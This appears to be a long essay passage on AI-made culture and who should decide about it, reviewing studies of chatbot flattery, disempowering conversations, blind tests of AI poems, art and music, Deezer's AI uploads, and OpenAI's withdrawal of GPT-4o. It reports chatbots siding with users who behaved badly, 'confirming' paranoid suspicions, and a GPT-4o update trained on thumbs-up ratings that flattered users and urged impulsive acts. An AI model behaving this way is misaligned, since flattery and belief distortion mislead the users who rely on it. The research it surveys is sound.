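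Companies often train chatbots on people's reactions to brief, separate conversations, which is when companionable behaviour is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a company that did this would overestimate how much its customers would enjoy the chatbot after a month. The remedy is to keep asking customers how much they enjoy it. This supports trusting people's reports, because the participants' own later enjoyment corrected their first impressions and no expert had to overrule them.

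### Praise for a chatbot that takes one's side

A first impression can also be wrong about things other than how long a pleasure will last. People who ask for advice usually want to know whether they are right, and an adviser can please them by saying yes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how often chatbots do this and how it affects people.

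The researchers first compared 11 AI models with human advisers. The models approved of users' actions or plans 49% more often than the advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers had been judged by other members to have behaved badly, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. In one case, described by The Decoder, somebody had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

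Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people described a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with an approving or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got approval became more convinced that they were in the right, by 25% after the live chat and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes. They were also 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or try to put things right. Yet they rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted them more, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back.

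The ratings did not reveal a problem that the raters would have had trouble seeing. Someone who has just become surer of being right will naturally think that an adviser who agreed was perceptive, and some participants described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair". People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much.

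The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to take a neutral reply as approval. The difference between the groups might therefore come from flattery making people more self-righteous, criticism making them humbler, or both, so it is unclear how much of the difference the approving chatbots caused.

The live chat results are harder to judge because the researchers heard only one side of each real quarrel and couldn't tell who was in the wrong. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had at least agreed that the person was. Some participants in the live chat had presumably behaved badly and needed to hear it, but others may have spent years apologising to someone who treated them worse. For them, becoming more confident and less eager to make up could be an improvement. The experiment shows that a chatbot's approval changes what people think and that people like the approval.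 Whether the change is for the worse depends on the facts of each quarrel, or on a general view that people should be readier to apologise.

People also rated the approving chatbot after a single session. Kirk and colleagues found that an early lead can shrink with use, so users might eventually tire of constant agreement or learn to discount it. That would be a reason for some optimism, but users might lose a friend before it happens.

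### A million and a half conversations

Experiments can show what chatbots do to people under controlled conditions, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* examined about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers, two of whom had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, were looking for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that

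- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- their value judgements are not authentic to their own values, or
- their actions don't fit those values.

The paper gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is scrubland, which would distort their beliefs. It might pressure them to rank jobs above nature when they care more about nature. Or it might write a public comment that doesn't reflect their position, which they might send because they are short of time.

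The definition uses people's own values as the standard, but it leaves out their influence over culture. A prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values counts as situationally empowered. So would a listener who understood what was happening to the town's music and regretted it, but could do nothing about it.

The researchers could seldom tell a person's values from a transcript, so they mostly graded each conversation's *potential* to disempower, from none to severe. They used a small AI model to filter out the 93% of conversations that seemed irrelevant and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, to grade the rest. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, found in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In typical cases, the chatbot told users that their suspicions of a plot against them were "CONFIRMED". Severe potential to distort value judgements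 or actions was rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

These figures give little support to the idea that chatbots commonly take over people's minds. But so many people use chatbots that these rates still imply a large number of troubling conversations. At the same rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting beliefs.

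To find out whether users minded, the researchers examined another set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. By the Bayesian test, a thumbs up was therefore weak evidence that a conversation had this potential, although the researchers graded most of the conversations that users liked as harmless.

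The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Some users had come to believe something false and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or cancelling subscriptions, and their conversations also got better ratings than average. Ratings were much worse than average when users had sent a message the chatbot wrote, or adopted its moral judgement, and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me".

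The comparison can't show that people detect distorted actions and judgements but not distorted beliefs, because the graders used expressions of regret to identify many of the distorted actions and judgements. Users who write that they regret following the chatbot's advice will tend to press thumbs down, while those who sent a bad message and remain proud of it would mostly have been left out of this group. With false beliefs, the graders could look for people acting on the belief, and most of these people still held it. In both cases, the ratings followed what users thought of the conversation at the time.

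The finding about value judgements is the weakest. Among the 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found no case in which a distorted value judgement had clearly taken hold, and no confirmed example to check the grader against. It is therefore unclear what the cases the grader flagged among the rated conversations had in common.

Developers sometimes train chatbots on users' ratings, so if users prefer replies that mislead them, training could produce more such replies. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program that scores possible replies and steers a chatbot's training towards those with high scores. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose among them. The replies it chose were about as disempowering as the replies overall. The preference model was also trained to favour honesty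 and harmlessness, which may have offset the effect of users' approval, but it did not reduce the problem.

### From advice to songs

A defender of popular choice could accept all of these results and deny that they matter for art. Advice can be false, and people usually ask for it because they want the truth, so a flattering answer fails them even if they enjoy it. A song makes few claims that could be false, so there is normally no hidden fact that would show someone was mistaken to like a cheerful chorus.

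This objection works well against applying the flattery experiments to music. Someone who wants a song to dance to and gets one has what they asked for. The experiments would apply to some uses of culture, as when a novelist asks a chatbot whether a manuscript is any good, or a person reads stories partly to understand people unlike themselves. Personalized stories that always made the reader the hero would fail that person much as a flattering adviser does. But a critic would first have to find out whether the reader wanted understanding, because many readers want an escape.

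The other two findings transfer more easily. A trap can form around any product that becomes harder to do without as other people take it up, and shared culture has often been like that. Schoolchildren, for example, watch a series so that they can join in at lunch. Bursztyn and colleagues found hints of the same pattern with luxury goods, which many people in a hypothetical survey would have preferred not to exist. TikTok is itself a large part of popular culture, and its users copy songs and dances from one another. Liking and wanting can differ for anything people do repeatedly, though songs may not be like companions in this respect, because listeners can drop a tune they have tired of without feeling that they are abandoning someone.

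Laboratory chatbots may also be poor substitutes for the ones people choose for themselves, though one study suggests they can reproduce some of the real experience, at least for people used to AI companions. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a plain research chatbot once a week. By the third week, their view of it had moved close to their view of their own companion. We can't assume that an artificial set-up could also reproduce people's experience of a favourite singer.

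A more direct study would give some listeners an app that adapts its songs to them and others an app with a fixed catalogue, and follow both groups for a year. If the first group used the app more and more while enjoying it less, the finding about chatbots would extend to music. If their enjoyment lasted and they still endorsed the habit on reflection, the critic would lose an important argument.

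### Who graded the conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic model decided which of Anthropic's conversations were disempowering, using rules that the researchers had developed with the help of other Anthropic models. To check the model's grades, one person graded 50 conversations on seven scales. The model gave exactly the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, though the second figure is less impressive than it sounds because there were only four levels. A check on 50 conversations also could not detect rare errors. If the model wrongly gave one harmless conversation in 1,300 the worst grade, that alone would produce the figure of 0.076%. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

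A better grader would still have to apply somebody's idea of a good conversation. In one of the rules' examples, a user asks whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates, and the AI answers that it was disrespectful. This counts as mild potential for distorting the user's values. In another, parents want their child to study engineering, the child wants to study art, and the AI says the parents are right, which counts as moderate potential. In the ideal reply to such cases, the AI asks what matters to the user and leaves the verdict to them.

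The researchers took this ideal partly from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, and hold that people must discover their values for themselves. Believers who look to scripture for their values could object to this, as they might to the abortion interviews. According to the paper, though, deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering. But since the grader usually has no information about a user's values, it has to treat repeated requests for moral verdicts as a warning sign. A devout user who sincerely wants instruction could get the same grade as one who has lost confidence in their own judgement.

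This is a different fault from Adorno's. The rules don't rank anyone's taste, and they class entertainment choices and feedback on creative work as low stakes. Someone who let Claude pick every song they heard would probably get a low grade for it, even though this is close to what worries critics of AI-made culture. The rules reflect a common modern view that morals, money and relationships matter more than music. Adorno would have called this view a mistake. Most listeners would probably agree with it, but the study can't test it because its grading assumes it.

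The cases of regret are the least exposed to this problem, since the users themselves judged that something had gone wrong. But only 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations contained signs that someone had acted against their own values. The researchers expect the true figure to be higher, because people who regret a message may never go back to tell the chatbot. To find the missing cases, researchers could contact a random sample of consenting users a month later and ask whether they stood by what they had sent or decided, without revealing how the model had graded the conversation. If people with severe grades stood by their decisions as often as everyone else, the rules for judging values and actions would be measuring the researchers' ideal of independence more than any failure of the users to live by their own values. False beliefs would need a separate check against the facts, because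 people who still hold a false belief will also stand by what they sent or decided.

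## Blind tests of AI-made work, and what labels change

Claude's users sometimes regretted a message because the words weren't really theirs. People can be similarly mistaken about a song or a poem when they don't know who made it. Researchers can hide who made a work, ask people whether they like it, and then reveal the maker to see whether their opinion changes.

### Poems for people who rarely read poems

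Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran the best-known early test in 2024, using ChatGPT 3.5, a model now long outdated. They asked it for poems in the style of ten well-known poets and used the first ones it wrote. In one experiment, 1,634 people each read five real poems and five imitations and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In another, 696 people rated ten poems for quality. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate from the same data in *Beauty Is Human* (2026) that people who had to guess the authorship gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 out of 7 and the human poems 4.18.

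Porter and Machery's explanation is that the AI poems were easier to understand. In the guessing experiment, 90% of the readers said they read poetry a few times a year at most. The comparison of ratings was also uneven, because nobody rated a poet against an imitation of the same poet. The human poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Dorothea Lasky, while the AI poems imitated five other poets. Chaucer's medieval English alone probably put some people off.

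The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied with *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). A post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), says that complaints about people's poor taste don't much weaken the result. These two views are compatible, because the poems may be banal even though people preferred them.

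### Expert and lay readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested whether trained readers would choose differently. They recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of prize-winning authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, and three AI models got the same instructions and sample passages. The 28 writers and 516 lay readers with college degrees then judged unlabelled pairs of passages, one human and one AI. The writers never judged their own work.

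The researchers repeated the test with versions of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned, which means trained further, on the complete works of a single author. They did this for 30 living authors. Readers chose the AI passage about this often:

| Question and type of AI | Expert readers | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written: AI with instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Better written: fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% |
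| Closer to the author's style: AI with instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style: fine-tuned AI | 74% | 80% |

The figures for AI with instructions only are conversions of the odds ratios in the paper.

The strongest support for the elitism charge is in the top row, where experts usually rejected writing that lay readers slightly preferred. But the passages were unlabeled, so the experts weren't reacting to a label. They tended to reject passages that a detection program scored as AI-like, and clichés partly explained this. Fine-tuning removed most of these AI-like habits. The program flagged 97% of the earlier AI passages but only 3% of the new ones, and the experts now chose AI writing more often than not. If they count as Mill's competent judges, they ruled against human writers, including themselves and their colleagues.

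The experts also agreed with one another far more than the lay readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.41 for writing quality in the first test and the lay readers scored 0.08. Trained readers may notice real differences that others miss, or they may have learned the same preferences at similar schools, as Bourdieu would suspect. The low figure for lay readers is a problem for anyone who claims to speak for popular taste, because these readers hardly shared a taste. The lay readers were also well educated, so the study compares two educated groups and provides little evidence about the wider public.

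The test was also narrow because readers saw short imitations of existing voices. A model that can imitate Han Kang for a page may not be able to invent a voice or sustain a novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a much larger *New York Times* quiz, in which 54% of more than 86,000 self-selected readers preferred the AI passages.

### Loving a picture and thinking a person made it

The largest test of images comes from the blog Astral Codex Ten. In 2024 its author posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and 11,123 readers guessed which were made by humans. They were right 61% of the time on average. The author had chosen well-regarded human works and removed AI images with obvious defects, so the result doesn't show how well people would do with a random image online.

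Chen and colleagues analysed the 9,152 people who had also named and judged a favourite. AI images made up 56% of the favourites, slightly more than their share of the pictures. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, while others judged the same pictures to be human-made 55% of the time. After adjusting for how human each picture looked to everyone and how readily each person answered "human", the researchers estimated the difference at 22 percentage points. This difference was nearly the same for AI-made and human-made favourites.

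Among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, and four-fifths of those thought a person had made it. This doesn't make them hypocrites, just as a vegetarian who enjoys a soup without knowing that it contains beef stock hasn't shown that she wants meat. She wanted the soup to be meatless as well as good. The result does count against the claim that AI pictures are always recognisably ugly.

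A small music study, *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), similarly found that of the 34 people who preferred an AI-made piece of calm music, 32 thought a human had composed it.

Chen and colleagues can't say whether people like a work more because they think a human made it, or think a human made it because they like it. They suggest an experiment based on mood research showing that people stop relying on a feeling once they notice that it came from something irrelevant. For example, a researcher might point out to cheerful viewers that the sunshine has lifted their mood. If the viewers had been treating their pleasure as a sign of a human maker, the link between liking a picture and thinking a human made it should weaken.

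### What happens when people are told

Porter and Machery told some readers that every poem was by a human poet and others that every poem was by AI. Both groups read the same poems, but those told that the poems were by humans rated them 0.81 points higher on a 7-point scale. This difference is smaller than the advantage the AI poems had in the blind ratings, so an AI label can remove much of an AI poem's lead without reversing it.

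In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used *Exercises in Style* by the French writer Raymond Queneau, which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of them and asked 556 people which passage better matched a given style, such as Cockney or a sonnet. People chose the AI version 55.3% of the time without authorship labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% when the labels were swapped.

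The label for the human version named Queneau, so some of the shift may reflect respect for a famous author. Haverals and Martin tried neutral labels only on AI models acting as judges, and the models were still biased in favour of human authorship. In the main experiment, swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34 points, compared with 14 for people. If a company used such models to decide which stories to promote, and told them who wrote each one, the models might mark down AI writing more harshly than the company's readers would.

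Other experiments have found smaller effects or none. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 Americans one of two very short stories, both written by Claude, and credited it to a human, to Claude or to no one. Average ratings out of 7 were 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with neither, differences small enough to be chance. The study was too small to rule out a slight penalty for AI, but the stories with no named author rated lowest, which suggests that the AI label had little effect.

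In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) played AI-made music excerpts to 178 people. They told one group that AI had composed the music, told another that it came from film soundtracks, and asked a third to guess whether each piece was human or AI. Of everything the researchers measured, people's general attitude to AI best predicted how much they liked the music. The earlier music studies they review had mixed results. An experiment with string quartets found no significant bias against computer composers, while another study found some among Irish folk musicians.

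### Prejudice, a clue to quality, or caring who made it

When a label lowers a rating, one explanation is prejudice. The listener finds the same notes lifeless after learning that a machine chose them. Haverals and Martin report that evaluators judged identical features in opposite ways depending on the label, as we would expect if they were prejudiced.

The label may instead work as a clue to quality. Someone who has heard a lot of bad AI music can reasonably expect the next AI song to be bad too. This explanation makes most sense when people can't easily judge the work for themselves, and less when they have already judged it. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated an image, and their ratings fell after they learned that AI had made it.

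People may also care who made a work. Many would rather have a letter from a friend than an identical one from a company, without being wrong about how well it is written. Stammer and colleagues describe earlier research in which an AI label lowered people's liking for classical music but not for electronic music. A general prejudice against machines should have affected both kinds of music, but people who value a human presence might well look for it more in a string quartet than in a dance track.

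People may care partly about effort. Todasco and Cesare's readers thought the story had taken about 148 minutes to write if it carried the human name and 6 minutes if it carried Claude's. Even among those who knew it was Claude's, people who imagined more work enjoyed it more, though they may have imagined more work because they enjoyed it. *Struggle Premium* (2026) proposes visible effort as one reason people value human art more highly than AI art of similar quality. To separate the effect of effort from that of human authorship, researchers could describe one story as something a person wrote in six minutes and another as an AI draft that a person spent six weeks revising.

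A different experiment could help separate the three explanations. Listeners would first rate songs without labels, then learn that a large audience had liked the human and AI songs equally. The researchers would reveal who made each song and offer each listener one to keep, charging a little more for the human ones. People who had used the label only as a clue to quality should now go by their own ratings and save the money, while people who care who made the music should often pay extra for a human song.

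Prejudiced listeners might pay too. The researchers could show each listener their blind ratings a month later and ask whether they stood by the choice. A listener who felt foolish would be treating the reaction as a prejudice, while one who said "I knew it was no better, and I wanted the one a person sang" would be expressing a preference. This wouldn't settle every case, because people can calmly stand by a prejudice. If an orchestra hires fewer women when it can see the players, being sure of its reasons doesn't excuse it. But the orchestra wrongs those women, and it is less obvious that a listener who prefers a human singer wrongs anyone.

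Defenders of AI-made culture gain most if prejudice explains why people think less of work once it is labelled as AI-made. They can then say that people love the work until someone reminds them to disapprove, so the label penalty is itself a kind of snobbery. But defenders who trust people's choices must also accept choices based on who made the music. If listeners care about that, hiding it is deception that even consumer sovereignty rules out.

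Critics of AI-made culture have the strongest case if people really care whether a human made the work. They can then object to an unlabelled stream of AI songs by appealing to what listeners want, without having to rank the songs. If people treat the label only as a clue to quality, neither side gains much, because the penalty for work labelled as AI should fade as AI work improves and people get used to it. Critics who think the harm is lost influence don't need any of the three explanations to be true.

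### Ninety thousand songs a day

These experiments put a human work and an AI work side by side, which a streaming service rarely does. In October 2026 the French service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days, according to Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Those tracks drew between 1% and 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, generated to inflate play counts and collect royalties. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) puts fraud across the whole catalogue at 8% of streams that year.

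AI tracks make up more than half of a day's uploads. If they draw 2% of streams and 85% of those streams are fraudulent, genuine listening to them accounts for only 0.3% of all streams (0.02 × 0.15 = 0.003).

The number of uploads is therefore almost useless as a measure of demand. It shows that songs have become cheap to make and that some people hope to profit from them, with or without an audience. Deezer's head of research told Michigan Public (2025) that his team had looked for a new musical scene or a shift among young listeners and found neither. He called much of the material spam.

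Concluding that listeners have rejected AI music would be just as hasty. Deezer removes the AI tracks it detects from automatic recommendations and leaves them out of its editors' playlists, and the company says this is why they get a small share of listening. A listener will mostly hear such a track only after searching for it or following a link, and few people search for a song they have never heard of. AI tracks are also recent uploads measured against the whole history of recorded music, and most new songs by unknown humans presumably get few plays too.

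Patchy evidence from other services suggests more listening. The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reports that AI bands on Spotify get millions of streams without telling listeners how they make the music. Deezer's chief executive says that 43% of users who switch from other services already have AI tracks in their playlists, according to The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists*. But one track is enough to be counted, and many of these users may not know they have one. Deezer also sells its detection tool to other companies, so it gains if people think hidden AI music is widespread.

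Many listeners may be unable to tell AI-made music from human-made music. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, Ipsos gave 9,000 adults in eight countries a blind test with two AI songs and one human song, and 97% couldn't tell them apart (Deezer, 2025). Someone guessing separately about each song would get all three right 12.5% of the time, so a 3% success rate may mean that these particular songs misled people, not just that they had no idea. Three songs are too few to represent AI music. Most respondents (80%) wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, so they cared whether music was AI-made even though most of them couldn't hear the difference.

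Deezer could measure demand much better by letting its system recommend AI tracks to a random group of willing users as often as comparable new human tracks. Half would see the labels during the trial, and the other half only after it ended. If people saved and replayed the AI tracks as often as the human ones, the present 1–3% share would reflect Deezer's policy more than its users' taste. The difference between the two halves would show how much labels matter when people listen to music without being asked to rate it.

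### The quarrel over "slop"

The American dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster chose "slop" as its 2025 word of the year, defining it as low-quality digital content made with AI, usually in quantity. The definition combines the quality of the work, the use of AI and the volume produced, and people who argue about slop are often arguing about different parts of it.

Critics such as the music writer Ted Gioia object to the work itself. In a passage quoted in The Star's *Everyone complains about 'AI slop,' but no one can define it* (2025), Gioia calls slop art flat, stale and listless. The columnist replies that, with one word changed, the passage would read like an old attack on pop art. Like Greenberg's misjudgements of kitsch, this resemblance is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that Gioia is wrong about the pictures.

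Other people call a work "slop" because of who or what made it. In *Stop Calling It AI Slop*, the blogger oracleofkin objects to those who dismiss a work as soon as they hear that AI was involved, and calls the term "a moral shortcut dressed up as aesthetic judgment". The blind tests support part of this complaint. If someone admires a picture but calls its composition poor after learning that AI made it, they are reacting to its origin. They may have a good reason to care who made it, but they should give that reason instead of criticizing the composition.

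The word "slop" can also be a way of claiming status. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words 27 July 2026* (2026) lists "tasteslop", meaning AI-made content that looks stylish but is bland. In its example sentence, originality "may be the last status symbol left". This fits Bourdieu's view of taste as a marker of status, because once anybody can generate a tasteful living room, people who want to stand out need a new way to tell real taste from the imitation.

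Furze (2026), in *What is AI slop?*, prefers to define slop as anything that takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce. This definition doesn't mention quality or AI. It fits a ten-page report that somebody generated in seconds and sent to a colleague who has to read it, but it fits songs less well, because listening to one for pleasure takes hardly any effort.

Kommers and colleagues argue that slop is worth studying partly because people collectively want more content than humans can supply. In *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) reply that this argument neglects the social and technical setting in which slop appears. Deezer's figures partly support their reply, since most streams of AI tracks in 2025 may have come from fraud rather than from listeners who wanted more music.

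The complaint about volume is the easiest to defend against the charge of snobbery. A new singer whose song is released on the same day as 90,000 AI tracks may be harder to find, even if those tracks are all good. Listeners who like AI songs have the same trouble finding the ones worth hearing.

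## Who decides: companies, states, citizens and users

Deezer kept AI-made tracks out of its recommendations without asking its listeners. A listener who would have loved a few of those tracks might call this paternalist, and whether that is fair depends on Deezer's reasons. If the company wanted to stop fraudsters from collecting royalties, it was protecting musicians and itself, but if it thought AI songs were bad for the people who enjoy them, it was making the kind of judgement that people attack Adorno for.

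### What makes an act paternalist

Gerald Dworkin, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism, proposes three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y if

- X's act, or failure to act, interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy,
- X does this without Y's consent, and
- X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

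Dworkin finds the first condition the hardest to pin down. He imagines a father who doesn't trust one of his children with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it isn't obvious that the father has interfered with anyone's liberty. A company that stops offering a product could make the same defense.

A soft paternalist interferes only to make sure people know what they are doing and are choosing freely. In Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would hold him back until he knew about the danger, then let him cross if he still wanted to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. A soft paternalist might support labels on AI songs, but would have to accept an informed listener's decision to keep playing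 them.

People can also be wrong about means or about ends. Someone who cares more about safety than convenience but doesn't wear a seatbelt has chosen the wrong means, as has a listener who wants to sleep but plays songs until two in the morning. A motorcyclist who would rather feel the wind in their hair than be safe has made no such mistake, so forcing a helmet on them overrules their ends. Most of what Adorno disliked about ordinary listeners concerned their ends, so forcing his standards on them would take this second, more ambitious kind of paternalism.

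Adding an option is usually easier to defend than removing one. But a new option can also leave people worse off, as it did the students who would have paid to get rid of TikTok.

### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o, twice

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and took it away from most users at once. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting online, many under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours (Techzine, *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*) and restored the model for paying subscribers (The Decoder, 2026, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow, likely for good*).

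However, users who chose GPT-4o could no longer be sure of getting it. Wu recounts that in September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models now had the warmth and creative help people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure probably understates demand, because free users couldn't choose the model, and it still amounts to about 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users.

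Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs run its models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) says this access will also end, on 14 January 2027. In October 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI, 2026) reported that the campaign was continuing. One supporter had proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it, while keeping the training data and methods secret. People could then run GPT-4o without OpenAI, but nobody could recall it if it proved harmful.

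### An appeal the company had trained

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models by scoring possible replies on several criteria, including whether users like them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o trained with an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

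The small group of users who tried the GPT‑4o update before its release liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt "slightly off", though none had explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, but began withdrawing it three days later and subsequently described the launch as "the wrong call". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

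OpenAI has since promised to block a launch when its testers have serious doubts, even if trial users like the new model. It also said it would add tests for flattery to its reviews. When the doubts are about flattery, blocking a launch is less open to the charge that a few employees are putting their taste above everyone else's, because flattery is easier to check than taste. A tester can describe a terrible plan and see whether the model approves of it.

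OpenAI had already removed the April update from the model that people protested losing in August, so that update alone can't explain their attachment. Still, OpenAI had helped create a want that it then stopped satisfying. By Hayek's argument, the want isn't worthless just because OpenAI helped create it. But OpenAI's role makes it unfair to blame the attachment entirely on the users, and it gave the company a reason to make the loss easier for them. Users had almost no time to adjust in August and about two weeks in January.

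### Whether the users were right to object

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who snatches a child's plate and says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!"

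Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a protest about rights. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also used the language of rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. The sample is small, though, and angry people may tend to use both kinds of language.

Wu's larger study covers 61,846 posts up to March 2026. In 46% of the posts with an explicit demand, users asked OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and in 42% they asked it to restore or keep the model. These figures are provisional because a language model sorted the posts and Wu hasn't finished checking the results. Both studies cover only posts with the campaign's hashtag, so they don't show how many other users agreed with the protesters.

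The protesters could admit that GPT-4o flattered them and still object to its removal. An adult may prefer a warm companion that agrees too often to a cold one that is usually right, and many people choose their friends that way. After months of use, the protesters also knew a good deal about what they were choosing.

But users may not have known that the model was flattering them, since Cheng and colleagues found that people can mistake flattery for objectivity. The possible harm also goes beyond bad advice. In November 2025 lawyers filed seven lawsuits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to the Japanese incident register 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), the suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and too eager to please. These are allegations about a few people, but a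 product that nearly everyone enjoys can still be dangerous for some of its users.

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, makes a different argument for acting early. Once people treat a model as a companion, they experience a safety fix as the loss of that companion, so a company has only a limited time to make changes. In a sample of 150 posts from the first two days, Naito found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The posts show that people grieved, but not that their grief stops companies from acting. OpenAI gave way in August but retired the model six months later, so the protest seems only to have delayed the retirement.

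Some people treat users' protests against a model's removal as a sign of dependence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. That may be true, but people also protest when a council closes a library, so protest alone doesn't show dependence. A critic who does treat protest as a sign of dependence can't also treat calm acceptance as one, because then either reaction would support the claim.

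Researchers could ask the protesters now, ten months after the retirement, how they feel about it. Relief would support the safety argument, as it does when former smokers are glad they quit. Indifference would be weaker evidence, because the protesters may have adjusted to the loss as Elster's fox did.

The retirement of GPT-4o itself probably wasn't paternalist by Dworkin's conditions. OpenAI's stated reasons were that few people used the model and that it wanted to concentrate on the ones most people use. Its real reasons may have been more mixed. Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

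The charge of paternalism better fits OpenAI's switching of models during emotional conversations. A user picked one model and got another without agreeing to the change, apparently for their own protection. A soft paternalist could defend this if the user was in crisis and perhaps not choosing freely, but it is harder to defend if the user was calmly discussing a divorce. OpenAI could instead have explained the known risks of GPT-4o and let adults decide whether to continue, though it would have had to keep paying to run it.

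### Four possible deciders

OpenAI made these decisions alone. A government, an assembly of citizens or the users themselves could make similar decisions, and people who dislike the result would have different ways to challenge it in each case.

| Who decides | Whose standard applies | Do the people affected take part? | Can they get it reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Its own mix of ratings, safety rules and costs | Through complaints and cancelled subscriptions | Quickly, but only if the company agrees |
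| A state | The government's or the law's idea of harm | As voters | Slowly, through elections, new laws or the courts |
| A citizens' assembly | What its members agree on | A few do, chosen by lot | When the assembly reviews its decision |
| A user with a filter | The user's own | Yes, each for themselves | At once |

A company can correct its mistakes faster than a government or an assembly because it doesn't need anyone else's agreement, but this also makes its concessions insecure. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August after users protested, then withdrew it again in February, and both decisions were its alone. Companies also have most reason to listen to the people who pay them. According to OpenAI, the feedback that brought GPT-4o back came from some of its paying subscribers.

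### Governments as judges of culture

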